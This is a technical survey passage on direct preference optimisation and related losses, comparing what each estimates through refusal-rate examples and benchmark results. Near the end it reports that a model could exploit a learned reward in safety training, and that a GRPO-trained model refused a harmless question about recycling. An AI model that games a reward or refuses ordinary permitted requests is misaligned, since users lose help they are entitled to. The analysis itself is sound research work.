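Won and colleagues derive the distribution of rejected responses that would make DPO move π_ref to a given target π* when the chosen responses come from π_ref. This distribution, p− ∝ π_ref · (π_ref/π*)^β, favours responses that are less likely under π* than under π_ref. In a test on small synthetic distributions, DPO with such data recovered the target, while four other losses did not get as close. Using this formula on a real model would require knowing π* in advance.

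SPIN (*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, 2024) directly uses the case p− = π_ref. It takes existing demonstrations as chosen responses and samples from the current model as rejected ones, then repeats the process with the updated model. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the loss has the same form as DPO's, with the current model as the reference.

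Repeating the update can bring the policy to p+ even when β is not 1. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that, for β of at least 1, each ideal round multiplies the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy by at most 1 − 1/β. With β = 5, at most 11% of the divergence remains after ten rounds. But with β below 0.5, each exact update would overshoot by more than the error it corrects. In the refusal example with β = 0.1, the policy would almost always refuse after one round and almost never after the next. Real training usually stops long before it reaches the exact optimum, which limits these swings.

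### Moving between the two readings

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the two readings can describe the same preferences. Independent sampling from p+ and p− always gives odds that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Conversely, for any rater who fits that model, some pair of distributions p+ and p− reproduces the rater's odds. For instance, the rater who prefers refusals by 3 to 1 has the same odds as a chosen source that refuses 75% of the time paired with a rejected source that refuses 50% of the time. The density ratio p+/p− is 1.5 for a refusal and 0.5 for an answer, and dividing the first by the second gives the odds of 3 to 1.

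These equivalent sources differ from the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the rater's own dataset. Suppose the dataset contains only mixed pairs, each with one refusal and one answer. Then 75% of the chosen responses and 25% of the rejected ones are refusals. Treating these shares as p+ and p− gives ratios of 3 for refusals and 1/3 for answers, and a quotient of 9 instead of 3. This calculation ignores the dependence between the two responses in a pair, since a chosen refusal always comes with a rejected answer. If the dataset also includes pairs of two refusals and pairs of two answers, from a model that refuses half the time, the same calculation gives about 2.8 instead of 3.

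The formula with p+/p− therefore applies only when the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. The loss estimates the log-odds of the two orders whether or not the responses are independent.

### DPO as a limit of InfoNCA

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive DPO from ranking NCE. Their method, InfoNCA, uses K responses per prompt, each with a numerical reward. The derivation imagines that one response in the group comes from a target policy

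π* ∝ π_ref exp(r/α)

and the others from π_ref. The reward temperature α determines how strongly the target favours high rewards. Since π*/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/α), the ranking NCE formula gives the probability that response y_i came from the target:

exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

InfoNCA trains the policy to match these probabilities, using β log(π/π_ref) as the score for each response. Training doesn't require samples from π*, because all K responses can come from π_ref and the rewards determine the probabilities.

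When there are two responses and α approaches zero, the probability of the higher-reward response approaches 1 and the loss approaches the DPO loss. If the rewards are 8 and 7, the better response has probability 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 0.1. As α falls, the target policy π* also puts more and more of its probability on the response with the highest reward, however slightly its reward exceeds the others and however unlikely it was under π_ref. In the limit, π* produces only that response, or divides its probability among those that tie.

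A positive β does not prevent this collapse. The proof that InfoNCA recovers π* uses log(π/π_ref) as the score, which corresponds to β = 1. For other positive values of β, the optimum is π ∝ π_ref exp(r/(αβ)), which also becomes deterministic as α tends to zero. *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (Yun, Kim and colleagues) similarly argues that RLHF and DPO encourage degenerate, deterministic solutions. But the DPO loss does not always have such an optimum. The limit as α tends to zero describes data in which the higher-reward response always wins. If a rater sometimes picks the other response, the odds are finite, and so is the optimal gap in implicit reward.

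Chen, He and colleagues tested InfoNCA on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, rated by GPT-4. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 7.34 with DPO and 7.63 with InfoNCA on all four responses. With only two responses, InfoNCA reached 7.38, so most of the gain seems to come from the additional responses rather than from using the size of the reward gap. This is plausible because, at the default α of 0.01, a reward gap of only 0.05 already gives odds of 148 to 1.

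The derivation assumes that responses come from π_ref, but the UltraFeedback responses came from various language models. This doesn't change the ideal optimum, because the loss for each group is lowest when the policy's probabilities match those computed from the rewards, wherever the responses came from. InfoNCA thus starts from two sources but has the same estimand as the rater reading, with numerical rewards in place of a rater.

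### Rejected responses as samples for a normalising constant

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, reach the DPO loss through maximum likelihood. Their method, MC-PO, defines a probability model

p_θ(y | x) = μ(y | x) · w(y) / Z_θ(x), where w(y) = [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]^β

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and μ is a proposal distribution that is easy to sample from. Chen, Liu and colleagues assume the chosen responses are samples from the target policy π* and maximise the probability that p_θ gives to those samples. The difficulty is the normalising constant Z_θ(x), the average of w(y) over all responses from μ.

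They estimate this average from the chosen response and one or more samples from μ. With a single sample y−, the negative log-likelihood becomes, apart from a constant,

−log w(y+) + log [w(y+) + w(y−)]

This is the DPO loss, with the rejected response used as a sample to estimate Z_θ(x). Two responses give a very rough estimate of an average over all possible texts, but the loss can still have the right optimum because ranking NCE is consistent with one noise sample per real sample.

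However, this procedure fits p_θ to the target, and p_θ is generally not the policy. The two are equal for every policy only if μ = π_ref and β = 1. A perfect fit means p_θ = π*, and solving for the policy gives π ∝ π_ref · (π*/μ)^(1/β). This is the formula of the source reading, with p+ = π* and p− = μ. Suppose again that the target refuses a prompt 50% of the time, and that both μ and π_ref refuse it 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, p_θ refuses 50% of the time at the optimum, as intended, but the policy that people use refuses more than 99.99% of the time.

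If rejected responses help because they are used to estimate Z_θ(x), using more of them should improve the results. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding more randomly sampled rejected responses brought little benefit. Win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were 33.7%, 33.7% and 34.4% with one, two and three rejected responses. The gains were larger when MC-PO selected rejected responses with a high implicit reward under the current policy.

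### Bregman preference optimization

Kim and colleagues' method, Bregman preference optimization, follows the rater reading. In their Proposition 1, the policy's odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. This is the formula used earlier to illustrate the effect of β, and it follows from d = log(a/b) by writing out the implicit rewards and rearranging. If it holds for every pair of responses, it determines the whole policy, because the probabilities must sum to one. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that every response has positive probability and that every preference could go either way.

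To turn the formula into a family of losses, they define two ratios for each pair:

R_data = P(y− preferred)/P(y+ preferred)

R = { [π(y− | x)/π_ref(y− | x)] / [π(y+ | x)/π_ref(y+ | x)] }^β

Proposition 1 is equivalent to R = R_data. The Bregman divergences used for density ratios can measure the difference between the two, and the unknown R_data cancels in the same way as the unknown density ratio did. What remains is an average over the same pairs with the two responses swapped, which turns R into 1/R. For a strictly convex function Ψ, the loss is

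E[ R Ψ′(R) − Ψ(R) − Ψ′(1/R) ]

The logistic choice of Ψ gives log(1 + R), which is the DPO loss. KLIEP gives R + log R, and least squares gives R² − 2/R, up to constants.

All these losses have the same optimum when the data include both orders of every pair, but they behave differently when a pair appears in only one order. As the policy ranks such a pair more confidently, R approaches zero. The DPO loss then levels off, and its push to widen the gap fades. The KLIEP loss keeps falling with an almost constant push, and the push from the least-squares loss grows.

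Kim and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on dialogue data with four different losses. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 48.5% of the time for DPO, 48.5% for KLIEP, 50.5% for least squares and 57.0% for SBA, a new loss with an adjustable emphasis on confidently ranked pairs. The SBA model's responses were also more varied than the DPO model's. All four losses have the same ideal optimum, so these differences must come from limited data, limited model capacity or incomplete training.

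### Objections to the NCE interpretation

Interpreting DPO as noise-contrastive estimation of a target policy requires several assumptions. The weakest is that the chosen responses are samples from that policy, which they rarely are. In MC-PO's experiments, some chosen responses were the top-ranked of seven from different language models. Others were those a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged best among six from the model being trained. A safety dataset may use human-written refusals. In each case, p+ is the distribution that the selection or writing process produced, which may not match the policy the developers want.

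If developers had samples from the target, they would have less need for DPO, because supervised fine-tuning on those samples would also recover the target with unlimited data, and without any rejected responses. Pan and colleagues find that DPO essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in a simplified online setting, where the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones.

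Another premise is that the rejected responses come from π_ref. NCE corrects for the noise by including the noise distribution in its formula, but DPO includes π_ref even when the rejected responses come from another distribution, p−. With β = 1, the result is π ∝ p+ · (π_ref/p−), so the correction leaves an error wherever π_ref and p− differ. Suppose the chosen source refuses 50% of the time and π_ref refuses 20%, but the rejected responses come from a different model that refuses 5%. The trained policy refuses about 83% of the time instead of 50%. Recovering p+ also requires β = 1, whereas developers use values from 0.1 to 5.

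Independence between the two responses is often doubtful too. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a chosen response made by editing the rejected one. When the original and its edited version appear together, the edited version is always the chosen one, so the odds in its favor are infinite. Picking the best and worst responses from one group also makes them dependent, because each choice depends on the other responses in the group.

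The density ratio is finite and positive only for responses that both sources can produce. Compliance–refusal data lack this overlap by design. If every chosen response to a harmful prompt is a refusal and every rejected one is an answer, the ratio is infinite for refusals and zero for answers. The ideal policy then always refuses that prompt, which would require an infinite gap in implicit reward. Even when the two sources do overlap, long responses can create a density chasm between them.

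### Which data fit which reading

Which reading fits a dataset depends on what would have to happen for the same two responses to appear in the opposite order. The rater reading applies if a rater would have to change their mind, and the source reading applies if each source would have to produce the other's response.

| How the pairs arise | Reading that fits | Ideal optimum |
|---|---|---|
| One model generates both responses and people pick the better one, as in Rafailov and colleagues' recipe | Rater | π_ref · exp(r/β) |
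| A judge with fixed scores picks the best of several responses | Rater who never varies | No finite reward gap |
| A large model writes the chosen response and a small one the rejected response, as for Olmo 3 | Source | π_ref · (p_large/p_small)^(1/β) |
| Demonstrations are set against the model's own samples, as in SPIN | Source, with p− = π_ref | (p+)^(1/β) · (π_ref)^(1 − 1/β) |
| An editor turns the rejected response into the chosen one | Neither | No finite reward gap |

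Some pipelines combine the two. Developers might take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected response from a weak one, then ask a rater to check each pair and discard those in which the rejected response seems better. The chance that a pair survives is then the product of the two sources' probabilities and the rater's probability of agreeing. If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds add up and the best score is

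log [p+(y | x)/p−(y | x)] + r(x, y) + C(x)

The filter adds the rater's reward to the difference between the sources without removing that difference. If the strong model refuses more often than the weak one, refusals still gain implicit reward even when the rater is indifferent between refusing and answering.

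## Losses that estimate absolute ratios or other divergences

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so raising or lowering both rewards by the same amount doesn't change it. Other losses score each response separately. This determines the level of the implicit rewards as well as the gaps between them, but some features of the data that cancel in DPO then affect the estimate. Below, u(y) denotes the implicit reward β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

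### NCA

Chen, He and colleagues derived a second method, NCA, alongside InfoNCA. InfoNCA uses ranking NCE, while NCA uses binary NCE to classify single responses as coming either from the target policy π* ∝ π_ref exp(r/α) or, equally often, from the reference model. With u(y) as the classifier's log-odds, the best implicit reward is

u(y) = log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y)/α − log E_ref[exp(r/α)]

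where E_ref averages over responses from the reference model. The last term depends only on the prompt, as C(x) does, but here the rewards determine it.

Ma and Collins showed that binary NCE needs scores with the same normalising constant for every prompt. A policy with β = 1 meets this condition because its probabilities always sum to one. With other values of β, the policy generally cannot match the ideal scores. Suppose the target refuses a prompt 50% of the time and the reference model refuses it 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, matching the ideal score for refusals would require a probability of 0.2 × 2.5¹⁰, or about 1,900. The best achievable policy refuses about 99.3% of the time, nearly as far from the target as DPO's optimum.

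For preference pairs, the limit of small α gives the loss

−log σ(u(y+)) − ½ log σ(−u(y+)) − ½ log σ(−u(y−))

The first term pushes the chosen response's implicit reward up and the second pushes it down. At the start of training, when u = 0, the upward force is twice as strong. It weakens as u grows. If a response is chosen in every comparison, the two forces balance at u = log 2, where the policy gives it 2^(1/β) times its reference probability. That is double at β = 1 and 1,024 times at β = 0.1. The rejected response is only pushed down, with a force that weakens as its probability falls.

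Across the whole dataset, −log σ(u) has weight p+ and −log σ(−u) has weight ½(p+ + p−), so the optimum is

exp u(y) = p+(y | x) / [½ p+(y | x) + ½ p−(y | x)]

NCA and DPO estimate different quantities, even when a Bradley–Terry rater produced the labels. Suppose a reference model that refuses 20% of the time generates both responses in each pair, and a rater prefers refusals to other responses by 3 to 1. Refusals win 28% of all comparisons, including those between two refusals, and NCA with β = 1 gives a policy that refuses 28% of the time. DPO with β = 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of refusing by 3, which gives a refusal rate of 43%.

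In experiments on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning pairs, DPO lowered the likelihood of chosen responses and NCA raised it. Mixtral-8x7B's average score on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks was 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, DPO lowered its score from 61.0 to 47.6, while NCA raised it from 61.0 to 62.8.

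A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. Chen, He and colleagues had first fine-tuned the larger model on UltraInteract's chosen responses, but not this one. Much of its gain with NCA could therefore come from imitating those responses, which NCA encourages more directly than DPO does. NCA lowered the model's HumanEval score from 28.1 to 26.8, while DPO raised it to 31.7. Chen, He and colleagues recommend NCA for tasks where correct answers are scarce, and suggest that DPO may suit general instruction following better.

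### Four losses and their divergences

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) and BCO (binary classifier optimisation) also score responses singly, so they can learn from unpaired responses labelled "good" or "bad". In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret both losses, along with DPO and RLHF, as estimators of a divergence between the chosen and rejected distributions. They match KTO to total variation, BCO to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and their own method, KLDO, to the KL divergence. They call DPO's divergence simply the "DPO-induced divergence".

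We can check these matches by minimising each loss directly. KTO's loss is one minus a value function, as *Insights into Alignment* (2024) writes it. Without its weights and reference point, it is

E_{p+}[1 − σ(u)] + E_{p−}[σ(u)]

Each response y contributes p+(y)(1 − σ(u)) + p−(y)σ(u) to the loss. This is linear in σ(u), so it is smallest at σ(u) = 1 if p+ is larger and at σ(u) = 0 if p− is larger. The minimum equals the smaller of the two probabilities, and summing these minimums over all responses gives 1 − TV, where the total variation TV is half the sum of |p+ − p−|.

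BCO is binary NCE with p− as the contrast distribution. Its loss, −E_{p+}[log σ(u)] − E_{p−}[log σ(−u)], is lowest at u = log(p+/p−). The minimum is log 4 − 2 JS, where JS is the average KL divergence from p+ and p− to their equal mixture.

KLDO minimises −E_{p+}[u] + log E_{p−}[exp u], which comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula for the KL divergence. This loss reaches its minimum, −KL(p+ ‖ p−), when u = log(p+/p−) + c for any constant c. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the same formula to interpret both RLHF and DPO as maximising mutual information.

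Suppose the two responses are independent. Let P be the distribution of ordered pairs, p+(y)p−(y′), and let Q be the same distribution with the order swapped. Substituting the optimal log-odds into the DPO loss gives log 2 − JS(P, Q). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS(P, Q), measures how well an ideal observer could tell a pair in its original order from a swapped one.

The table applies these results to a chosen source that refuses 50% of the time and a rejected source that refuses 20% of the time.

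| Loss | Lowest value | Divergence in the example | Best u for refusals and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 1 − TV | 0.30 | +∞ and −∞ |
| BCO | log 4 − 2 JS | 0.051 | 0.92 and −0.47 |
| KLDO | −KL | 0.22 | 0.92 + c and −0.47 + c |
| DPO | log 2 − JS(P, Q) | 0.096 | 0.92 + C(x) and −0.47 + C(x) |

The last column matters more for the trained policy than the divergence does. KTO's ideal optimum depends only on which source refuses more often. A policy at that optimum would always refuse, even if the chosen source refused 21% of the time and the rejected source 20%. In practice, the flat ends of σ slow the growth of the implicit rewards, and training stops before they become infinite.

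A policy may also be unable to reach these minima, because they fix the absolute level of the implicit rewards, while the policy's probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the reference model refuses 40% of the time and β = 1. BCO's ideal scores would require a refusal probability of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 and an answer probability of 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375. These sum to 1.375, so no policy can have both, and the best compromise refuses about 66% of the time. DPO can absorb the excess into C(x), and its optimum refuses 73% of the time.

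### The general f-divergence loss

All the divergences in the table except DPO's belong to the family of f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and R = p+/p−, the f-divergence is

D_f(p+ ‖ p−) = E_{p−}[f(R)]

Estimating it uses the convex conjugate f*(v), the largest value of vR − f(R) over all R. By this definition, f(R) ≥ vR − f*(v) for any v. Averaging over p− turns the term vR into an average of v over p+, so

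D_f ≥ E_{p+}[v] − E_{p−}[f*(v)]

with equality when v = f′(R). To turn this bound into a loss for a policy, set v = g(u), where g is an increasing "link" function that keeps v in the range where f* is finite:

L = −E_{p+}[g(u)] + E_{p−}[f*(g(u))]

The loss reaches its minimum, −D_f, at u = g⁻¹(f′(R)). *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) restates this general loss from the earlier work and lists links for six divergences. Its link for total variation, ½σ(u), covers only half of the allowed range from −½ to ½, so the total variation loss can fall only to −½ TV. This halves the estimated divergence without changing which responses the optimum favours.

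A method is alignment-consistent if its optimal policy has the form π ∝ π_ref · h(p+/p−), where h never decreases and is not constant, so a response gains at least as much relative to the reference model as any response with a lower density ratio. The formula for u gives this property because f′ and g⁻¹ never decrease. Alignment consistency is a weak guarantee, since KTO satisfies it with a step function that treats a ratio of 1.01 like a ratio of 100. DPO also satisfies it when the responses are independent, with h equal to the ratio raised to the power 1/β.

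The choice of divergence can considerably change what a loss estimates. In the example with refusal rates of 50% and 20%, R is 2.5 for refusals and 0.625 for answers. If the policy can match the ideal gap, then at β = 1 the listed losses for the Jensen–Shannon, KL and reverse KL divergences multiply the reference model's odds of refusing by 4. The factor is 2 for the Hellinger divergence and about 43 for Pearson's χ².

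These differences come from the links. With the link g(u) = f′(exp u), every loss with a smooth, strictly convex f would estimate log R. The result is the Bregman loss for density ratios with Ψ = f. *BSO* (2026) describes DPO as the logistic case of this family of Bregman losses. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) uses an f-divergence to replace the KL penalty that keeps the policy near π_ref, rather than to compare chosen with rejected responses.

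### On-policy reinforcement learning

Haldar, Mei and colleagues extend the f-divergence loss to settings with a numerical reward instead of preference pairs. They start from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses per prompt from the current policy. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

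Their method, f-GRPO, uses the above-average responses as samples from the aligned distribution and the below-average ones as samples from the unaligned distribution. Weights correct for how often the policy generates each response, so that the samples represent

D± ∝ max(0, ±(r − μ)) · exp(±r)

where μ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. These distributions never overlap, because no response is both above and below average. Their divergence is therefore always at its maximum, whatever the rewards, and the ideal update depends only on which responses beat the average. It gives all the probability to them. With exact updates, repetition raises the average reward until only the best responses remain. By contrast, exact GRPO updates leave some probability on below-average responses.

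The gains in mathematics were modest. Haldar, Mei and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on LIMR, a set of math problems. The model trained with GRPO solved 60.6% of the MATH500 test problems, and those trained with the six versions of f-GRPO solved between 61.2% and 61.9%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the GRPO model solved 8.5% and the f-GRPO models solved between 7.1% and 10.4%.

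For safety training, the reward comes from a learned model that the policy can exploit. The hybrid loss f-HAL reduces this risk by adding λ times the f-divergence loss on preference pairs to 1 − λ times the f-GRPO loss. Haldar, Mei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on compliance–refusal data and averaged each model's scores for robustness and general ability. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.2 with GRPO and 42.7 with DPO. It scored 66.3 with the best hybrid, only slightly more than the 66.1 it scored with the best loss on preference pairs alone. Adding f-GRPO improved the score for four of the six divergences at this size, but for only two of six in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

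After GRPO training, the smaller model refused harmless requests, including a question about how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. GRPO still had the lowest robustness score of any method, 12.3 out of 100, so the extra refusals didn't make the model robust. The hybrid model answered the recycling question, but this is a single example. The benchmarks for general ability don't measure over-refusal, so part of the hybrids' higher robustness could come from refusing too much.

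### Matching the chosen distribution

Some preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single reward can explain their choices. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, avoid the problem by making the distribution of chosen responses, p+, the target. Their method, DDRO, needs only separate samples of good and bad responses. It assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the two distributions,

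π_ref = t p+ + (1 − t) p−

with the same t for every prompt. This would hold if the reference model wrote all the responses and a labeller approved a fraction t of them on each prompt. Dividing by p+ and rearranging gives

p−/p+ = [π_ref/p+ − t] / (1 − t)

DDRO replaces p+ on the right-hand side with π and fits the resulting ratio with the logistic loss. At the optimum, π = p+ regardless of why the labeller approved those responses, so the policy also reproduces the labeller's inconsistencies. If 10% of the approved responses to a harmful prompt are harmful answers, the optimal policy gives such answers 10% of the time.

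With t = ½, the loss is log(2π_ref/π) for a chosen response and −log(1 − π/(2π_ref)) for a rejected one. The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, apart from a constant. The second grows without limit as the policy's probability approaches twice the reference probability. Higuchi and Suzuki observed spikes in the gradient and wrapped each term in a log-sigmoid function to suppress them. In tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters, DDRO matched or beat KTO and BCO on four of five benchmarks, and KTO was slightly ahead on the fifth, AlpacaEval.

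The log-sigmoid removes the proof that DDRO converges to p+, as Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out. Their method, RDRO, estimates a different ratio under the same assumption:

p+/π_ref = p+ / [t p+ + (1 − t) p−]

This can't exceed 1/t, because the denominator is at least t p+. With u = log(π/π_ref), the loss is

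The loss is (1 + t) log(1 + exp u) − u for a chosen response and (1 − t) log(1 + exp u) for a rejected one.

The loss pushes a chosen response's probability up until it reaches 1/t times the reference probability, and pushes it down beyond that. With t = ½, the RDRO loss is exactly the pairwise NCA loss with β = 1, and the limit of 2 corresponds to the balance point u = log 2. NCA and RDRO therefore give the same loss here, although they make different assumptions about where the responses came from. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related method, DIL, which also estimates p+/π_ref but assumes that rejected responses come from π_ref.

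Takahashi and colleagues prove a tighter error bound for RDRO than Higuchi and Suzuki prove for DDRO. The DDRO bound contains the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest positive probability under p+. A single 200-token response with probability 0.9 per token makes this factor larger than 10¹⁸. The RDRO bound doesn't contain this factor. However, both bounds concern the squared difference between π(y | x) and p+(y | x). For long responses, that difference is tiny even if the policy never produces them, so neither bound guarantees much about text.

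RDRO helped most on UF-G, a dataset with one labelled response per prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it won 17.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons with RDRO, 15.7% with DDRO and 9.3% with KTO. On a dataset with both a good and a bad response for every prompt, RDRO and DDRO each won about 17%, and DPO won 16.0%. Takahashi and colleagues set t to ½ for this dataset, so RDRO was using the pairwise NCA loss. DPO did better than RDRO with the smaller Qwen models, winning 12.4% against 8.8% at 3 billion parameters.

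### Prompt mix in unpaired data

Losses on unpaired data compare two pools of prompts and responses. Let m+(x) be the share of prompt x in the chosen pool and m−(x) its share in the rejected pool. The ratio that such a loss estimates is

[m+(x) p+(y | x)] / [m−(x) p−(y | x)] = [m+(x)/m−(x)] · [p+(y | x)/p−(y | x)]

BCO's best implicit reward is therefore log(p+/p−) plus log(m+/m−). The second term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it doesn't indicate which is better, and DPO would cancel any such term. In paired data, every prompt puts one response in each pool, so m+ = m− and the term is zero even if the loss ignores the pairing.

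A policy can't raise the probability of every response to a prompt, so the extra term distorts its choice between them. In an example using BCO with β = 1, the chosen source refuses 50% of the time, and the reference model and rejected source each refuse 20% of the time. The optimal policy refuses 50% of the time if the prompt is equally common in both pools, 40% if it is four times as common in the chosen pool, and about 84% if it is four times as common in the rejected pool. The rate is so high in the last case because the loss mostly discourages answering, which is what the rejected source usually does.

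The ratio m+/m− is zero or infinite for prompts that appear in only one pool. If every harmful prompt in the data has an approved refusal and none has a rejected answer, the ratio is infinite for those prompts. The ideal implicit reward is then infinite for the refusals and undetermined for harmful answers, which appear in neither pool. The loss has no term that lowers the probability of harmful answers to these prompts, although raising the probability of refusals leaves less for everything else.

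DDRO and RDRO rule out this problem by assuming the same prompt distribution in both pools. If a labeller judges one response per prompt, this is equivalent to assuming that the approval rate t is the same for every prompt, because prompts with a higher approval rate end up more often in the chosen pool. The assumption is doubtful for safety data. If the reference model usually complies, labellers would approve most of its responses to harmless prompts but few of its responses to harmful ones, so the harmful prompts would end up mostly in the rejected pool.

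UF-G has 6,088 approved responses and 9,644 rejected ones, all to different prompts, so nothing in its construction balances the prompts between the two pools. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that approval rates may vary between prompts, but found that RDRO's AlpacaEval results changed little with t. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness, so this doesn't show that refusals are equally insensitive to t. One remedy, which Takahashi and colleagues suggest, is to let t depend on the prompt. Another is to train a classifier to predict the pool from the prompt alone, then use its odds to reweight the examples.

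The table compares the losses, assuming equal prompt mixes and implicit rewards that can reach their ideal values.

| Loss | What the implicit reward estimates | Absolute level fixed? | Assumption about raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-odds of the two orders, which equal differences in log(p+/p−) for independent sources | No, C(x) is free | Bradley–Terry if the result is to be a reward, otherwise none |
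| NCA on pairs | log [p+/(½p+ + ½p−)] | Yes | None |
| KTO | Which of p+ and p− is larger | No finite level | None for this result, though prospect theory inspired the loss |
| BCO | log(p+/p−) | Yes, apart from any offset built into the loss | None |
| KLDO | log(p+/p−) + c | Up to one constant for all prompts | None |
| f-GRPO | Which responses beat the average reward | Depends on the link, often infinite | None, but it needs a numerical reward |
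| DDRO and RDRO | log(p+/π_ref), with β = 1 | Yes | No preference model, but a constant approval rate t |

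## What the estimate leaves undetermined

Kim and colleagues argue that ratios determine the whole policy, but this is true only if we know the ratio for every pair of responses. A preference dataset typically supplies one ratio per prompt.

### Which ratios the comparisons fix

The possible responses to a prompt can be treated as points, with a line between two points if the dataset compares those responses often enough to estimate their odds. Multiplying the probability ratios along a path gives the ratio between any two responses on it. With N responses, N − 1 well-chosen lines connect all the points and determine the policy. If the points fall into separate groups, the data determine the ratios within each group but not how much probability each group gets. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, and each line connects only two, so any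 real dataset leaves almost all of them unconnected.

Suppose a harmful prompt has three possible responses: two refusals (A and B) and a harmful answer (C). The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset compares only A with B, A wins 80% of the time, and β = 1. Minimizing the DPO loss requires π(A)/π(B) = (0.45/0.45) × (0.8/0.2) = 4, and many policies satisfy this.

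| Policy (A, B, C) | Refusal rate | DPO loss | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 10% | 0.50 | 1.78 |

All three policies reach the lowest possible loss, −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2. They differ in the implicit reward of C, which is 0.47 below A's in the first policy, 1.73 above it in the second and 3.92 above it in the third. No comparison in the data constrains this difference, but comparisons between B and C would determine it. If B also beat C 90% of the time, B would have to be 40.5 times as likely as C, and the optimal policy would refuse 99.5% of the time.

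*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same structure, in which the data cover two of three responses and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. Its proof that the minimum is unique assumes that the data, the reference model and the policy all cover the same responses. Kim and colleagues' claim holds under that kind of assumption, so the two results don't conflict.

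*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han et al., 2025) describes the problem as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. If the loss requires a ratio of 20 to 1, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy it, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002. The two probabilities can rise only until they sum to one, but they can keep falling toward zero. The paper adds a second constraint, for example that their sum stays the same as under the reference policy. In the A/B/C example, this constraint selects the first policy, which refuses 90% of the time.

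Their practical version instead holds the sum of the two log-probabilities constant. Here that would require probabilities of 0.90 and 0.225, which is impossible because they add up to more than 1, though they impose the constraint only as a penalty. The method beat DPO on MT-Bench with models of up to 13 billion parameters. But two long responses together have almost no probability, so constraining them does little to determine how the remaining probability is divided between other refusals and harmful answers.

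### Coverage and the KL penalty

RLHF has no comparisons involving C either, but its KL penalty applies to responses the policy generates, so the penalty rises if the policy starts giving C often. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but its loss doesn't use responses sampled from the policy during training.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this difference by proving that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee anything about the RLHF objective. Global coverage means that, for some finite C_glo, no policy can give any response more than C_glo times its reference probability. The paper's counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference model never gives. If β = 0.1 and the implicit rewards of the other two are each too low by just 0.01, each has about 90.5% of its optimal probability. The missing 9.5% goes to the third response,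 which makes the KL divergence infinite.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO might never produce the policy in this counterexample. Language models also give every text some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite, but this doesn't restore the guarantee. Song and colleagues show that, under global coverage, the shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C_glo times the typical error in the implicit reward. A single response with a reference probability of seven in ten billion makes C_glo at least 1.4 billion.

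Song and colleagues' analysis of RLHF with bounded learned rewards requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Their hybrid method, HyPO, gives DPO some of this protection against gaps in coverage by adding a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. In the A/B/C example, a very small penalty would select the policy closest to π_ref among those where the probabilities of A and B are in a 4 to 1 ratio. That policy refuses about 88% of the time.

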